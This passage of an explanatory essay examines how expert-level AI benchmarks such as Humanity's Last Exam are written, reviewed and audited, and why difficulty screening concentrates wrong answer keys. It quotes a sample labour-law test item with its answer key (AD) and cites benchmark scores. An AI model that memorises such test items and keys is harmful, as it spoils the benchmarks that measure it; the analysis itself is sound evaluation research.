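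> C. A farm labourer who picks strawberries.
> D. A hotel receptionist whose contract forbids her to discuss her pay.
> E. A designer who is an independent contractor and not an employee.
>
> In which cases did the company break the Act? Give the letters in alphabetical order, without spaces.

The key is AD. There are $2^5 = 32$ possible sets of letters, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 17% if the answer were a number from zero to five. Any labour lawyer can check the key in a few minutes. The question is still unsuitable for Humanity's Last Exam, because strong AI systems would almost certainly get it right. The lawyer could make it harder by adding workers from the Act's more obscure exceptions, but her client's case doesn't depend on those.

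### What the rewriting leaves out

The test question leaves out much of the lawyer's skill. She had to ask the client what her job was and what she had said to whom, recognise that the case fell under the National Labor Relations Act (which the question now names in its first sentence), and tell the client what to do, including the deadline for filing a complaint. A system could answer AD reliably and still be bad at all of these tasks.

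The rewriting also removes the hard cases. The warehouse manager in the question can hire and dismiss people, so nobody will dispute that she is a supervisor. Competent lawyers might disagree about a team leader who draws up the rota but can't dismiss anyone. A client would have good reason to consult a lawyer about that case, but the potential for disagreement makes it a poor fit for a test that needs one definite answer.

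The main construct validity objection to the conventions is that they exclude open questions, contested questions and requests for an explanation, which take up a lot of experts' time. Guha and colleagues say that most legal benchmarks use multiple-choice or classification tasks, which miss two essential parts of legal reasoning: identifying the relevant principle and applying it to the facts. Benchmark builders also sometimes remove examples on which people disagree, which in law can be the most interesting ones.

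The objection also applies outside law. For *DOLOMITES*, a benchmark by Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 266 experts in 25 fields supplied 519 writing tasks that they do regularly. The tasks include planning a lesson, listing possible radiotherapy regimens for a cancer patient, and writing a catalogue entry for an exhibition. Other experts judged that about 61% of the tasks would take between an hour and a week. Hardly any would fit the conventions of Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers asked specifically for writing tasks, so the collection doesn't measure what share of expert work is open-ended, but it shows that such work is common in very different professions.

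### How widespread the problem is

The review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how far other test builders have dealt with this. They began with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remainder and selected the final 445.

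Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 78% of the articles defined the ability they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing systems, so readers of the rest often couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck. About a third compared the systems with people.

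These percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. But reviewer error could not plausibly account for the difference between "fewer than 10%" and a majority.

Some of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues would help with the conventions described here. Test builders should check separately whether a system can produce the required answer format, and let it try again if it can't. They should also try the same question in different wordings, and state what they gave up by choosing a format that is easy to mark. Some realistic tasks can still be marked automatically. One of the review's examples of a real-world task is writing a database query, which a program can run to see whether it works.

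### Can closed-ended questions stand in for open ones?

The obvious reply to the objection is that people can check the answers to closed-ended questions and compare the results. Someone who doubts the key AD can look up the Act. Two laboratories that give the question to the same system will mark its answer the same way, and testing next year's systems will cost almost nothing. If lawyers have to read every answer, the test's builders can afford to run it only a few times, and Guha and colleagues point out that the results lose relevance as companies update their models.

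How good this reply is depends on whether systems that do well on closed-ended questions also do well on open ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a simple way to think about this, the latent factor model. In its usual form, with scores measured from their average, it says that

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the score of system $i$ on test $j$, $f_i$ is the system's level of some underlying ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test reflects that ability, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. If a closed-ended law test and a set of essays that lawyers had marked both had a high $\lambda$ for the same ability, the cheap test could stand in for the expensive one.

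A high correlation wouldn't be enough, because newer AI systems tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores in law and chemistry probably rise together too. The closed-ended law test would also need to predict scores on the legal essays better than the chemistry test does. Until someone shows that, the reply justifies using closed-ended questions, but not treating the scores as a measure of how well a system would do an expert's job.

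A partial remedy is to ask systems for long answers and mark those answers against a list of criteria. Scientists wrote FrontierScience's research questions, which should each take at least three to five hours and come with criteria worth ten points in total. An answer passes if a model marks it at seven points or more. GPT-5.2 passed 25% of these questions and got 77% of the short-answer questions right. The research questions may be harder, so the gap doesn't show that the two sets measure different abilities.

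This kind of marking takes more judgement, and OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes it as less objective than checking a final answer. In a sample question about modified dye molecules, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over certain positions in the molecule, and half a point for mentioning limitations without focusing on that lack of control. Two careful markers could easily disagree about an answer that falls between those two descriptions.

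The choice of marker may also affect the scores. Guha and colleagues report that language models used as judges tend to favour long answers and answers from their own model. GPT-5 marked the research questions, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 shared first place. However, Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the marks that models and people gave. They had also discarded or rewritten questions that OpenAI's models answered well, which should have put those models at a disadvantage.

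Grading by criteria allows a question to call for an explanation, but it doesn't allow for much disagreement about the answer. Wang and colleagues dropped any question if its writer and a reviewer could not agree on it. A legal benchmark with the same rule could ask for a full page of advice about the warehouse manager, but it might well leave out the question about the team leader.

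## What reviewers check and what they leave unchecked

The makers of a benchmark often state that its questions passed expert review. That can mean any of three jobs:

- Coaching is helping the writer to improve a question, for example by asking her to state how many decimal places she wants.
- Judging fit is deciding whether a question follows the benchmark's conventions and is hard enough.
- Verifying is finding out whether the answer key is right.

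The biologist who reviewed the invented lily question coached the botanist by asking which plant was the mother, and judged the question's fit when he objected to "and why". He did not verify the answer, which would have required him to look up how lilies form their seeds and do the calculation himself.

Judging fit and verifying also take different knowledge. Balepur and colleagues had two graduate researchers in computer science check questions against their 19 writing rules. Both had experience with multiple-choice questions but no special knowledge of the many subjects involved. One labelled every question and the other labelled 50 for each rule, and they agreed more than 80% of the time. Balepur and colleagues decided against using crowdworkers because earlier research had found that they disagree with experts on a quarter of such ratings. Two people with the same background can share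 a blind spot, and it is probably hard to tell whether a wrong option in pharmacology is plausible without knowing some pharmacology. Still, judging fit seems to depend mostly on practice with the rules, while verifying depends on knowing the subject and often takes hours.

### Three to five minutes per question

In the first round of Humanity's Last Exam, every reviewer had a graduate degree in their field. Phan and colleagues found them through Outlier, Scale AI's platform for recruiting people to write and check material for AI developers. After some training, each reviewer looked at ten or more questions that the organisers had already reviewed. Reviewers then picked questions in their own subject, starting with those that had no reviews yet. Each question got one to three reviews.

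Phan and colleagues put the average time for a review at three to five minutes, which is not long for everything they asked of a reviewer:

1. Read the question, the key and the rationale, and compare them with the rules on form and content.
2. Confirm that the AI systems had really failed, because the automatic marker sometimes rejected a right answer.
3. Give a score from 0 to 5, or choose "Unsure".
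4. Write detailed and respectful feedback for the contributor.

Reviewers gave 0 to questions that broke the basic rules, for example by asking for a proof. Questions with faults the contributor could fix scored higher. A question in Portuguese got 1 and a request for a translation, and a badly formatted one got between 1 and 3, depending on how much work it needed. This seems well designed as coaching, because contributors got written feedback from someone in their own field while they could still fix the question.

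The two rounds had different scales, which look like this in shortened form:

| Score | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Doubts about the fit or the answer | (no such option) |
| 0 | Discard | Discard |
| 1 | Too easy, or needs major revisions | Not sure, or needs major revisions; an organiser decides |
| 2 | Borderline difficulty; needs some revisions | Needs minor revisions; an organiser decides |
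| 3 | Challenging, but below graduate level | Easy, or difficult only in an artificial way |
| 4 | Graduate level, or sufficiently challenging | Borderline: not interesting, or a model got it right |
| 5 | Top-notch | Good enough to include |
| 6 | (no such score) | Among the best in its category |

None of the numbered scores refers to whether the answer key is right. The organisers did ask first-round reviewers to check that the answer made sense as a possible response to the question, but excused them if they lacked the background or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. A reviewer who follows this advice will notice if a question asks for a year and the key is "copper", but probably won't notice if the key is 1743 and should be 1734. Reviewers who doubted the answer could choose "Unsure", which was also the option when a contributor seemed suspicious. So three reviewers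 could each give a question the top score without any of them working out the answer.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and after the release they offered rewards to people who reported errors. Accepting it in round one was understandable, given that there were 13,000 questions to review. One three-minute review of each takes 650 hours, and three five-minute reviews of each take 3,250. Most of the questions were going to be dropped anyway, so it made sense to check whether a question fit the rules before spending hours solving it.

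### Choosing the best questions in round two

That argument is weaker for round two. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that 13,000 submissions were narrowed to 6,000 candidates, and then to 2,500 public questions and a private set of unstated size. The organisers could have asked someone to solve each of the 6,000 candidates, or better still just the final few thousand, before publication. Instead they audited samples, and round two was mainly another judgement of fit.

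The organisers chose second-round reviewers from among the people whose first-round feedback had been especially good and thorough. This is a sensible way to find good coaches, but a less certain way to find people who catch wrong answer keys. Someone who writes thorough comments may well check answers thoroughly too, but the organisers couldn't test that because they didn't yet know which keys were wrong.

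The second-round reviewers scored each question and read the earlier feedback, and the organisers then approved questions based on the reviewers' comments. This round caught artificial difficulty, a problem that the first-round scale hardly covered. A question got 3 if, like the economist's hyperfactorials, it was hard only because it involved a huge calculation or required running code, since the AI systems had no tools for either during the test.

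But second-round reviewers could see the earlier reviews, so their scores were not independent. According to the organisers' guide to the scale, a question deserving a 5 usually had a 3 from the first round, and one deserving a 6 usually had a 4 or 5. Seeing earlier reviews helps keep standards consistent. However, if the first reviewer accepted the answer key without checking it, the second saw a favourable review and had little reason to check the key again.

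The public set had 2,700 questions at first. Phan and colleagues then removed questions in which readers had correctly reported errors, along with questions that were easy to find online. They replaced some of these with questions from a reserve, which left 2,500.

### Benchmarks with stricter review

Several newer benchmarks put more effort into verifying. They are all much smaller than Humanity's Last Exam, which makes this easier.

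| Benchmark | Who reviews | What they see | Grounds for dropping a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | One to three people with graduate degrees, then selected reviewers and organisers | Question, key and rationale | Breach of the rules, or a low score |
| VIALS | One or two experts who answer the question, and another who judges fit | Question and images; those who answer don't see the key | Experts' answers differ and they reach no consensus |
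| FrontierScience (research questions) | At least two experts, then a final expert pass | Question, marking criteria and worked solution | Writer and reviewer cannot agree |
| QuestBench | Two reviewers in each of three rounds | Question, key and marking criteria | Wrong answer, a shortcut, or lasting disagreement |
| BioEVAL | Head of the writer's research group, then the central team | Question, key and a rationale for every option | Ambiguity or weak support that revision doesn't cure |

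For VIALS, Lau and colleagues divided the review among different people. A second expert, and often a third, answered each question without seeing the key and wrote a detailed justification, which took 16 minutes on average. Another expert judged whether the image was realistic and whether the question could be answered from it. Reviewers then marked the experts' answers, along with some from AI systems, before settling the key. They could also accept a range of values if, for example, two careful people read a gel blot slightly differently, which a single writer might not have anticipated.

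The reviewers for FrontierScience saw everything, including the solution. Wang and colleagues required one independent review for each short-answer question and two for each research question, where marking is less precise. Experts in each field then went through the whole set again, and the organisers published 60 of more than 200 research questions. Having two reviewers solve 200 research questions without help, at three to five hours per question, would have taken 1,200 to 2,000 hours.

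*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* describes three successive checks of each QuestBench question. In the answer check, two reviewers knew the answer key, but they could not simply accept the writer's argument for it. Each had to find authoritative sources for the key and look for other correct answers. In the check of the marking criteria, two reviewers marked sample answers to see whether their scores matched. In the check for shortcuts, reviewers tried at least three different searches to see whether any led straight to the answer. Reviewers did not see each other's assessments. If they disagreed, the question went back to its writer, and the organisers removed it if the disagreement continued.

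QuestBench also had a rule that Humanity's Last Exam would have benefited from. If the marking criteria turned out to be unclear, the organisers revised them and sent the question back to the answer check. The repeat check is useful because a repair can introduce an error into a correct answer key. When the biologist asked for a whole number, the botanist had to turn "6x" into 72, and any mistake in that multiplication would have come after he had read her rationale. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems understand industrial machines, had a similar rule. After a faulty question was repaired, an independent solver had to work out the answer from the corrected version without seeing the stored answer. Of the 67 questions with a marking record at the test's two lowest levels, 20 have a result from such a solver, and 19 of those results matched the stored answer. That is encouraging,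 but with only 20 results the true rate of agreement could easily be as low as 80%.

For BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues asked writers to explain every option, usually in under 200 words each, so reviewers could see why the writer thought each option was right or wrong. The head of the writer's own research group reviewed the questions first. That person knows the subject and will feel responsible for what the group submits, but may have trained the writer and is likely to share the writer's beliefs. The central team then checked details such as formatting, duplicates and the consistency of the keys. They also planned to have groups in the same subfield check each other's work, but hadn't finished this when they tested the AI systems. A later check across groups covered 40 questions with extreme results and led them to withhold 21.

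### GPQA's experts and outsiders

GPQA, from 2023, used the best-known earlier scheme. Experts in the same field answered each question, and their answers were used to verify the key. Highly educated people from other fields then tried the question with access to the web. Their answers couldn't verify the key, but they showed whether the question was "Google-proof", so the outsiders' failed attempts were, in effect, a judgment of fit.

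The experts got 70% of the questions right, according to the figure Wang and colleagues quote. The outsiders got about a third right, although they typically spent more than half an hour on each question. This gap was good evidence that the questions required training in the field. The 30% that the experts got wrong didn't necessarily have incorrect answer keys, because some experts admitted their mistakes after seeing the explanation.

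Checking whether clever outsiders can answer a question with a search engine is now mostly of historical interest, because a question they can't answer may no longer be hard for an AI system. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, well above the experts. But having experts answer before they see the answer key is as useful as it was in 2023.

### Why a blind answer is stronger evidence

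A reviewer who reads a rationale follows the writer's reasoning. If the writer forgot an assumption, the rationale will probably omit it too, and the reviewer may supply it without noticing. A reviewer who answers blind has only the wording, as the AI system will. If her answer matches the key, either the key is right or she and the writer independently made the same mistake. If it differs, the key may be wrong, she may have made a mistake, or the question may be ambiguous, and the organisers want to know about all three.

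We can put rough numbers on this. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a key is wrong after a reviewer has agreed with it are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{right})}$$

The last fraction distinguishes a good check from a poor one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and that reviewers who read the rationale approve 95% of the right keys and 60% of the wrong ones. They approve 855 right keys and 60 wrong ones, so 6.6% of the approved keys are wrong. Now suppose that blind reviewers find the right answer to 80% of the questions with right keys, and match only 5% of the wrong keys. They agree with 720 right keys and 5 wrong ones, so 0.7% of the keys they agree with are wrong. These percentages are invented, and none of the benchmarks above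 was checked with both methods on the same questions, so we don't know how large the advantage is in practice. But a wrong key usually comes with a rationale that persuaded its author, and that rationale probably persuades some reviewers too.

The blind reviewers in this example also disagree with 275 keys, of which 180 are right. If the organisers dropped every question on which the two experts differed, they would lose many good ones, probably including the hardest, so the follow-up discussions in VIALS are an important part of the design.

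Reading the rationale can be nearly as good a check as solving the question when the rationale is a derivation. A mathematician can check each line of a proof without having found it herself. Reading is a much weaker check when the rationale amounts to "I have seen this in the laboratory" or cites a book that the reviewer doesn't open. The answer format also matters, because two people who independently get 72 almost certainly didn't do so by luck, but they might have if they were choosing from four options.

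A reviewer can both answer a question independently and check it against the evidence, but she has to answer first because she can't forget the recorded answer once she has seen it. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical explanations, eight experts answered a sample of the questions without the source paper, then read the evidence and rated each question's quality. At least five of the eight chose the recorded answer for 94% of these questions. That threshold is fairly lenient, because it allows three experts to disagree, but the result is still better evidence than if eight people had read the paper first and found the recorded answer convincing.

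Agreement between experts is also different from agreement with the key. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can settle insurance claims. Two pairs of claims experts judged samples of the cases from the complete files, without the reference answers, and the members of each pair agreed on about 91% of their true-or-false judgements. Two people who both answered "true" most of the time would often agree by accident, so the makers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

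$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgements on which the two experts agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for one pair and 0.81 for the other, which implies chance agreement of a little over 50%. So the experts read the rules in much the same way, and a second expert can usually reproduce the first one's answer. To find out whether that answer matches the key, one also has to compare the experts' judgements with it.

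### When blind answering fails

Blind answering needs a second person able and willing to answer the question, and the most specialised questions may not have one. It is also slow. At 16 minutes each, one blind attempt at all 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam would take about 670 hours, close to the lowest estimate for the whole first round of review. But Lau and colleagues say that scientists in the relevant field find the VIALS questions straightforward. A hard problem in algebraic topology could take a day, so the actual time would be many times higher. Even for insurance claims, which plenty of people can assess, the blind check covered only about 10% of the case families. One of the four experts made 5,416 judgements, and the makers paid the equivalent of 35 days of the experts' regular pay.

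The second problem is that reviewers can share the question writer's mistakes. In the invented figures above, blind reviewers matched 5% of the wrong keys. If they matched 40% because they had learned the same error from the same textbook, 40 of the 760 keys they agreed with would be wrong. That is 5.3%, hardly better than when reviewers read the rationale. Suppose the botanist had believed the usual rule for flowering plants and recorded 48. A biologist answering blind would also have said 48, and his agreement would have looked like confirmation. In a benchmark with difficulty screening, the AI systems would have answered 48 too, and the screening would have rejected the question as too easy. So screening may remove some of the mistakes that everybody makes. It's less likely to remove a mistake common only among the few dozen specialists in a subject, and those are the people organisers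 would ask to check the key.

Blind review is less useful when the answer comes from a contributor's own unpublished experiments. If a contributor knows from three years at the bench that a certain reaction fails above a certain temperature, a blind reviewer can only make an educated guess, so whether she agrees with the answer key is weak evidence of whether it is correct. The organisers could ask to see the laboratory records, but then the reviewer would be reading a rationale again, though a much better one than usual. They could also leave such questions out, but then the test would cover only what is already in print.

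Adding reviewers helps catch ordinary slips. Phan and colleagues report that in their audits, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question and that the others had missed. Extra reviewers help less with mistakes the reviewers share, because a third reviewer from the same school of thought adds less than the first from a different one. BioEVAL's plan to have one research group check another's questions addresses this problem better than a second review in the same laboratory would.

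### Do reviewers make all questions alike?

People often worry that strict review removes what was unusual about a newcomer's question. The first-round reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam learned from the same instructions and examples. The organisers then promoted the reviewers whose feedback they liked best, and these reviewers could mark a question down for being uninteresting. An organiser who prefers number theory to heraldry could unintentionally spread that taste through both rounds. Ye and colleagues raise a related concern that BioEVAL concentrates editorial authority in a small group, because its central team settled the answer keys, revised the explanations and decided what to include. They plan a review panel from several institutions.

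Humanity's Last Exam tried to keep a variety of subjects. Its organisers told reviewers that questions about film, television, chess and riddles were acceptable, and that "graduate level" was a looser requirement outside science and engineering. The rules that applied to every subject mostly concerned the form of the questions.

There is a good case for uniform rules on form. If historians could ask for a phrase in any wording while physicists had to ask for a number to two decimals, a system's scores in history and physics would differ partly because the answers were marked differently. BioEVAL has a similar problem even with central editing. Only a few groups wrote the questions in each subfield, so Ye and colleagues cannot fully separate how hard a subfield is for AI systems from how those groups write questions. More uniform questions would make that easier. Written rules also help newcomers,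 who could otherwise learn an individual reviewer's taste only by submitting questions and seeing what happens.

A uniform rule can even protect disagreement. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) tests knowledge of the Islamic scholarly tradition, in which schools of law often give different answers to the same question. An AI system drafted the questions, and experts judged every draft by the same criteria. One criterion, "pluralism control", requires a question on a disputed matter to name the source, school or scholar whose position it asks about. This allows questions about every school to stay, when a reviewer might otherwise have dropped them as ambiguous or kept only those that matched his own school. The drawback, as with the question about Psalm 104, is that these questions all ask what somebody held.

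I don't know of any benchmark whose makers have measured whether review makes questions more alike, so I can't say whether it does.

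## Why faulty questions pass review, and how far experts disagree

Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam saw a question only after the organisers' website had tested it on several AI systems and they had failed it. This difficulty screening saved reviewers from reading tens of thousands of easy questions, but it also let through most of the faulty ones, meaning questions whose answer key is wrong or whose wording doesn't determine a single answer.

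Suppose a chemist writes a question whose answer is 63 but mistypes the answer key as 36. The AI systems all correctly answer 63, the marker compares that with her 36, and the website reports that every system failed. She would have seen the same message if she had written a good question that the systems couldn't answer. If she had typed the key correctly, she would have learned that her question was too easy.

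According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, text-only questions were tested on six AI systems, and a short-answer question passed only if all six got it wrong. Suppose an ambiguous question has two equally natural readings, and each system picks one at random and answers it correctly. The chance that all six miss the writer's reading is $(1/2)^6$, or less than 2%, so screening would remove nearly all questions of this kind. An ambiguous question passes when the writer intends an unusual reading and every system takes the ordinary one. Specialists write such questions when they rely on a convention of their field without stating it.

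### How screening concentrates faulty questions

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts and passed about 13,000 questions to reviewers. If 5% of the attempts were faulty and all of those stumped the AI systems, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions would be faulty, or 27%. If reviewers then threw out half of the faulty questions and none of the sound ones, 1,750 of the remaining 11,250 would be faulty, or about 16%.

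The general formula is simplest as a ratio of faulty to sound questions:

$$\frac{F}{S}=\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{p_F}{p_S}\times\frac{r_F}{r_S}$$

Here $F$ and $S$ are the numbers of faulty and sound questions in the finished benchmark, so the faulty share of the benchmark is $F/(F+S)$. The faulty share of the attempts is $f$. A share $p_F$ of the faulty attempts and a share $p_S$ of the sound ones pass the screening, and reviewers keep shares $r_F$ and $r_S$ of those that pass.

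In the example, every faulty attempt passes the screening, but only one in seven sound attempts does (9,500 of 66,500). Screening thus multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound attempts by seven, and review then halves it. The ratio goes from 5/95 to 0.184, which means 16% of the remaining attempts are faulty.

The reviewers and organisers dropped most of the 13,000 questions, including many sound ones. This doesn't change the result if they were twice as likely to keep a sound question as a faulty one, because only the ratio of $r_F$ to $r_S$ matters. But choosing the best questions reduces the faulty share only if faulty questions tend to look worse. A reviewer who prefers questions that seem very hard might favour the faulty ones.

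Stronger AI systems make this problem worse. If the systems had let through only 2% of the sound attempts, reviewers would have received 1,330 sound questions and the same 3,500 faulty ones, so 72% of the questions they reviewed would have been faulty. The real figure would probably be lower, because writers would make their questions harder. A test builder who screens questions with the best systems of 2026 therefore needs much better checks on answer keys than one who used GPT-4o.

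The 5% and the half are only illustrative. The website also counts each retry as an attempt. A writer with a sound idea may try ten versions before one beats the systems, whereas a question with a wrong answer key will usually beat them the first time. Faulty questions could therefore make up a smaller share of the attempts than of the different questions people tried to write.

The organisers later estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public answer keys. That is very close to 16%, but it doesn't confirm the assumptions, because quite different ones lead to the same place:

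| Faulty share of attempts | Faulty share after screening | Faulty questions that reviewers must remove to reach about 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | None |
| 5% | 27% | Half |
| 10% | 54% | Five in six |

The reviewers might have caught nearly everything or nothing at all, and the final rate alone can't tell us which.

There is some direct evidence that wrong answer keys are concentrated among the questions that AI systems fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams written for people, then checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam materials. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the two other exams with multiple-choice questions. The other very low-scoring questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question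 that the models couldn't see.

This is an easy way to find wrong answer keys in an ordinary exam, where it is unusual for everyone to fail the same question. It would have been much less useful for Humanity's Last Exam, because the AI systems had failed nearly every question that reached the reviewers, so failure did not distinguish a suspicious question from a good one.

### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

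In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, reported that a large share of the exam's chemistry and biology keys conflicted with published research. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, it audited the 321 questions in these subjects that had no image. It used an AI agent called Crow, which looks for evidence in scientific papers, together with independent experts in the subjects. The results fell into three groups:

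- Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answer keys.
- The literature supported about 50%.
- About 20% were "nuanced", which means that the result depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong answers at about 29%. FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

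Ríos attributes the high rate to the rule that a question had to defeat the leading AI systems. The arithmetic above shows that this rule could produce such a rate even if the writers were fairly careful, but not how much of the 29% came from this screening. A benchmark without screening would still have some wrong keys, because biology has many rules with exceptions and reviewers could skip rationales that took more than five minutes to check.

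The literature can contradict a correct answer key. The invented lily question from earlier could be wrongly flagged, because a general botany textbook would support 48 and the correct answer is 72. If a contributor took an answer from her own unpublished experiments, the published papers might all be out of date. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its literature agent could find errors that human reviewers had missed.

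These are good reasons to doubt individual verdicts, but they can't plausibly account for the whole result. A field would be in a very bad state if a third of its published claims relevant to exam questions were wrong. The organisers also found a substantial problem when they checked the same subjects themselves.

FutureHouse's 29% applies only to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which make up about 13% of the exam. People who say that 29% of the whole exam is wrong are extending the result to subjects that FutureHouse did not audit. One of these is mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam, and a mathematician can often check an answer key by following a derivation. If 29% of the 321 keys were faulty and 13% of the others were, the rate for the whole exam would be about 15%, so FutureHouse's figure is compatible with the organisers' estimate for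 the full set.

### What the organisers found when they checked

The organisers measure the expert disagreement rate, which is the share of sampled questions whose answer key qualified checkers do not accept. They ran two main rounds of auditing, in which students from top American universities had to solve each sampled question in full. When a student flagged an error, the student, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they reached a consensus.

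The first round was mainly a search for types of faulty question. It found open-ended questions, questions that depended on rounded numbers, and questions by authors whose other submissions had mostly failed review. The organisers removed or revised similar questions in the rest of the exam. They then audited a new sample and reached a final estimate of 15.4% for the public set.

That estimate has a wide margin of error. The *Nature* article gives the size of each sample as 200 questions, but the preprint by Phan and colleagues gives it as 300. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin would be about five percentage points with 200 questions and four with 300, so the true rate could easily be 11% or 19%. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 comes to 15.4%, so the organisers must have adjusted the raw count or left some questions out.

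The checkers were students at good universities, not specialists in subjects such as endosperm or Tiberian Hebrew, so calling them "experts" rather overstates their knowledge. A student could miss a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the question's author, or could drop a valid objection too easily when the author replied. Either would make the estimated error rate too low. A student could also object to a correct key because she didn't know an important paper. That would make the estimate too high, except that the author had a chance to answer.

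After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers separately reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers for each, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers argue that this largely explains FutureHouse's higher figure, and that each question needs several reviewers and a reply from its author.

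The 25% shows that the rule matters a great deal, but a rule that counts every dissent also flags more questions as reviewers are added. Suppose, as an invented example, that 150 of 1,000 answer keys are wrong, and that each reviewer catches a wrong key 40% of the time and mistakenly objects to a right one 5% of the time. With three independent reviewers, 239 questions would get at least one objection, but only 59 would get two or more. The same reviewers and questions could therefore yield a "disagreement rate" of 24% or 6%, depending on the rule, when 15% of the keys are wrong.

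The author's reply matters too, because she may know something that nobody else does. The lily botanist could settle the auditor's objection by sending one reference. But the author also has a stake in the outcome, since her name is on the paper and she may have won a prize. She usually knows far more about the subject than the person objecting, so if she is confident but wrong, her claim can be hard to challenge. The safest rule is probably to let the author submit evidence and have another specialist in her field decide.

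The organisers also rightly point out that some outside reviewers misunderstood the "most plausible option" questions, and that outsiders can't easily check answers that come from a contributor's own research. The organisers included questions based on such research to test knowledge that isn't readily available online. This explains why outsiders struggle to confirm those answers, but it doesn't give them more reason to believe the answers are correct.

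They also say that 15.4% is in line with other well-known benchmarks. This is a weak defence, because the benchmarks they cite include questions about photographs and ordinary passages of text, which reasonable people often describe differently. The same article describes its solutions as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", so readers can fairly expect less disagreement here.

### Three reasons to reject an answer key

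People may reject an answer key because it is wrong, because the question is ambiguous, or because specialists disagree about the answer.

One error that *Beyond Accuracy* found was a wrong answer key. The question asked for three sampling methods in order. The recorded answer was simple random, stratified, convenience, but the correct order was stratified, simple random, convenience. Nobody who understood the methods would defend the recorded answer. Once someone noticed the mistake, it could be fixed by marking a different option as correct, without changing the wording.

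A sample question from Humanity's Last Exam shows how an ambiguous question can be repaired. It asks how many "natural cotransformations" there are between two mathematical objects, F and G, which the writer builds from ∞-categories. Mathematicians model ∞-categories in several ways. The version in the *Nature* article states which model to use and what kind of functor F and G are, while the version in the preprint by Phan and colleagues omits both details. A mathematician who made a different choice from the writer might do every step correctly and still not reach the recorded answer. That answer could be right for the writer's intended reading, so changing it wouldn't help.

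Experts still disagree about the answers to some clearly worded questions, such as "Which branched off first from the other animals, the sponges or the comb jellies?" Zoologists have argued about this for years, with genetic evidence on both sides. The question has a correct answer, but nobody can yet record one that all the relevant specialists would accept. The writer could name a study to follow, much as the exam's Hebrew question names scholars, but that would change the question.

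The sponge question also shows how a checker's rule affects the result. Suppose its key is "comb jellies". A checker who asks whether published papers contradict the key will find some that do. If one dissent is enough to reject a question, this one fails as soon as someone who favours sponges reviews it. But if the author can reply, she might persuade the reviewers to accept her key as defensible. Reviewers working under these different rules could understand the science equally well and still record different verdicts.

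For Humanity's Last Exam, the choice of rule goes together with rates from 15% to about half:

| What counts as a faulty question | Which questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published literature contradicts the key, or the case is "nuanced" | Text-only chemistry and biology | About 50% |
| Published literature contradicts the key | Text-only chemistry and biology | About 29% |
| One expert dissents | Biology, chemistry and health subset | 25% |
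| Experts still disagree after a review by several people | Biology, chemistry and health subset | About 18% |
| Auditors still reject the key after hearing from the author | Sample from the whole exam | 15.4% |

The first two rates come from FutureHouse's audit and the others from the organisers. The rates don't all cover the same questions, so the definition doesn't account for the whole range. But the first two cover one set of questions and the next two cover another, and within each pair the definition alone makes a large difference. A stricter standard can raise the rate further. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions and accepted only 668 without changes. They put questions that experts still disputed in a separate "uncertain" group.

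To estimate how often the exam marks a right answer wrong, one would count the questions with wrong answer keys and add some fraction of the ambiguous ones. None of the five rates in the table measures this. The 15.4% is probably the best available estimate for the whole exam, because it comes from people who tried to solve the questions and then heard from the authors, but it could be several points too low or too high.

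### What the organisers repaired

The student audits led to the first repairs, which the organisers say took place before release, but more corrections followed. Scale AI announced a public set of 3,000 questions in January 2025. The organisers had cut it to 2,700 and then to 2,500 by 3 April, when they declared the set final.

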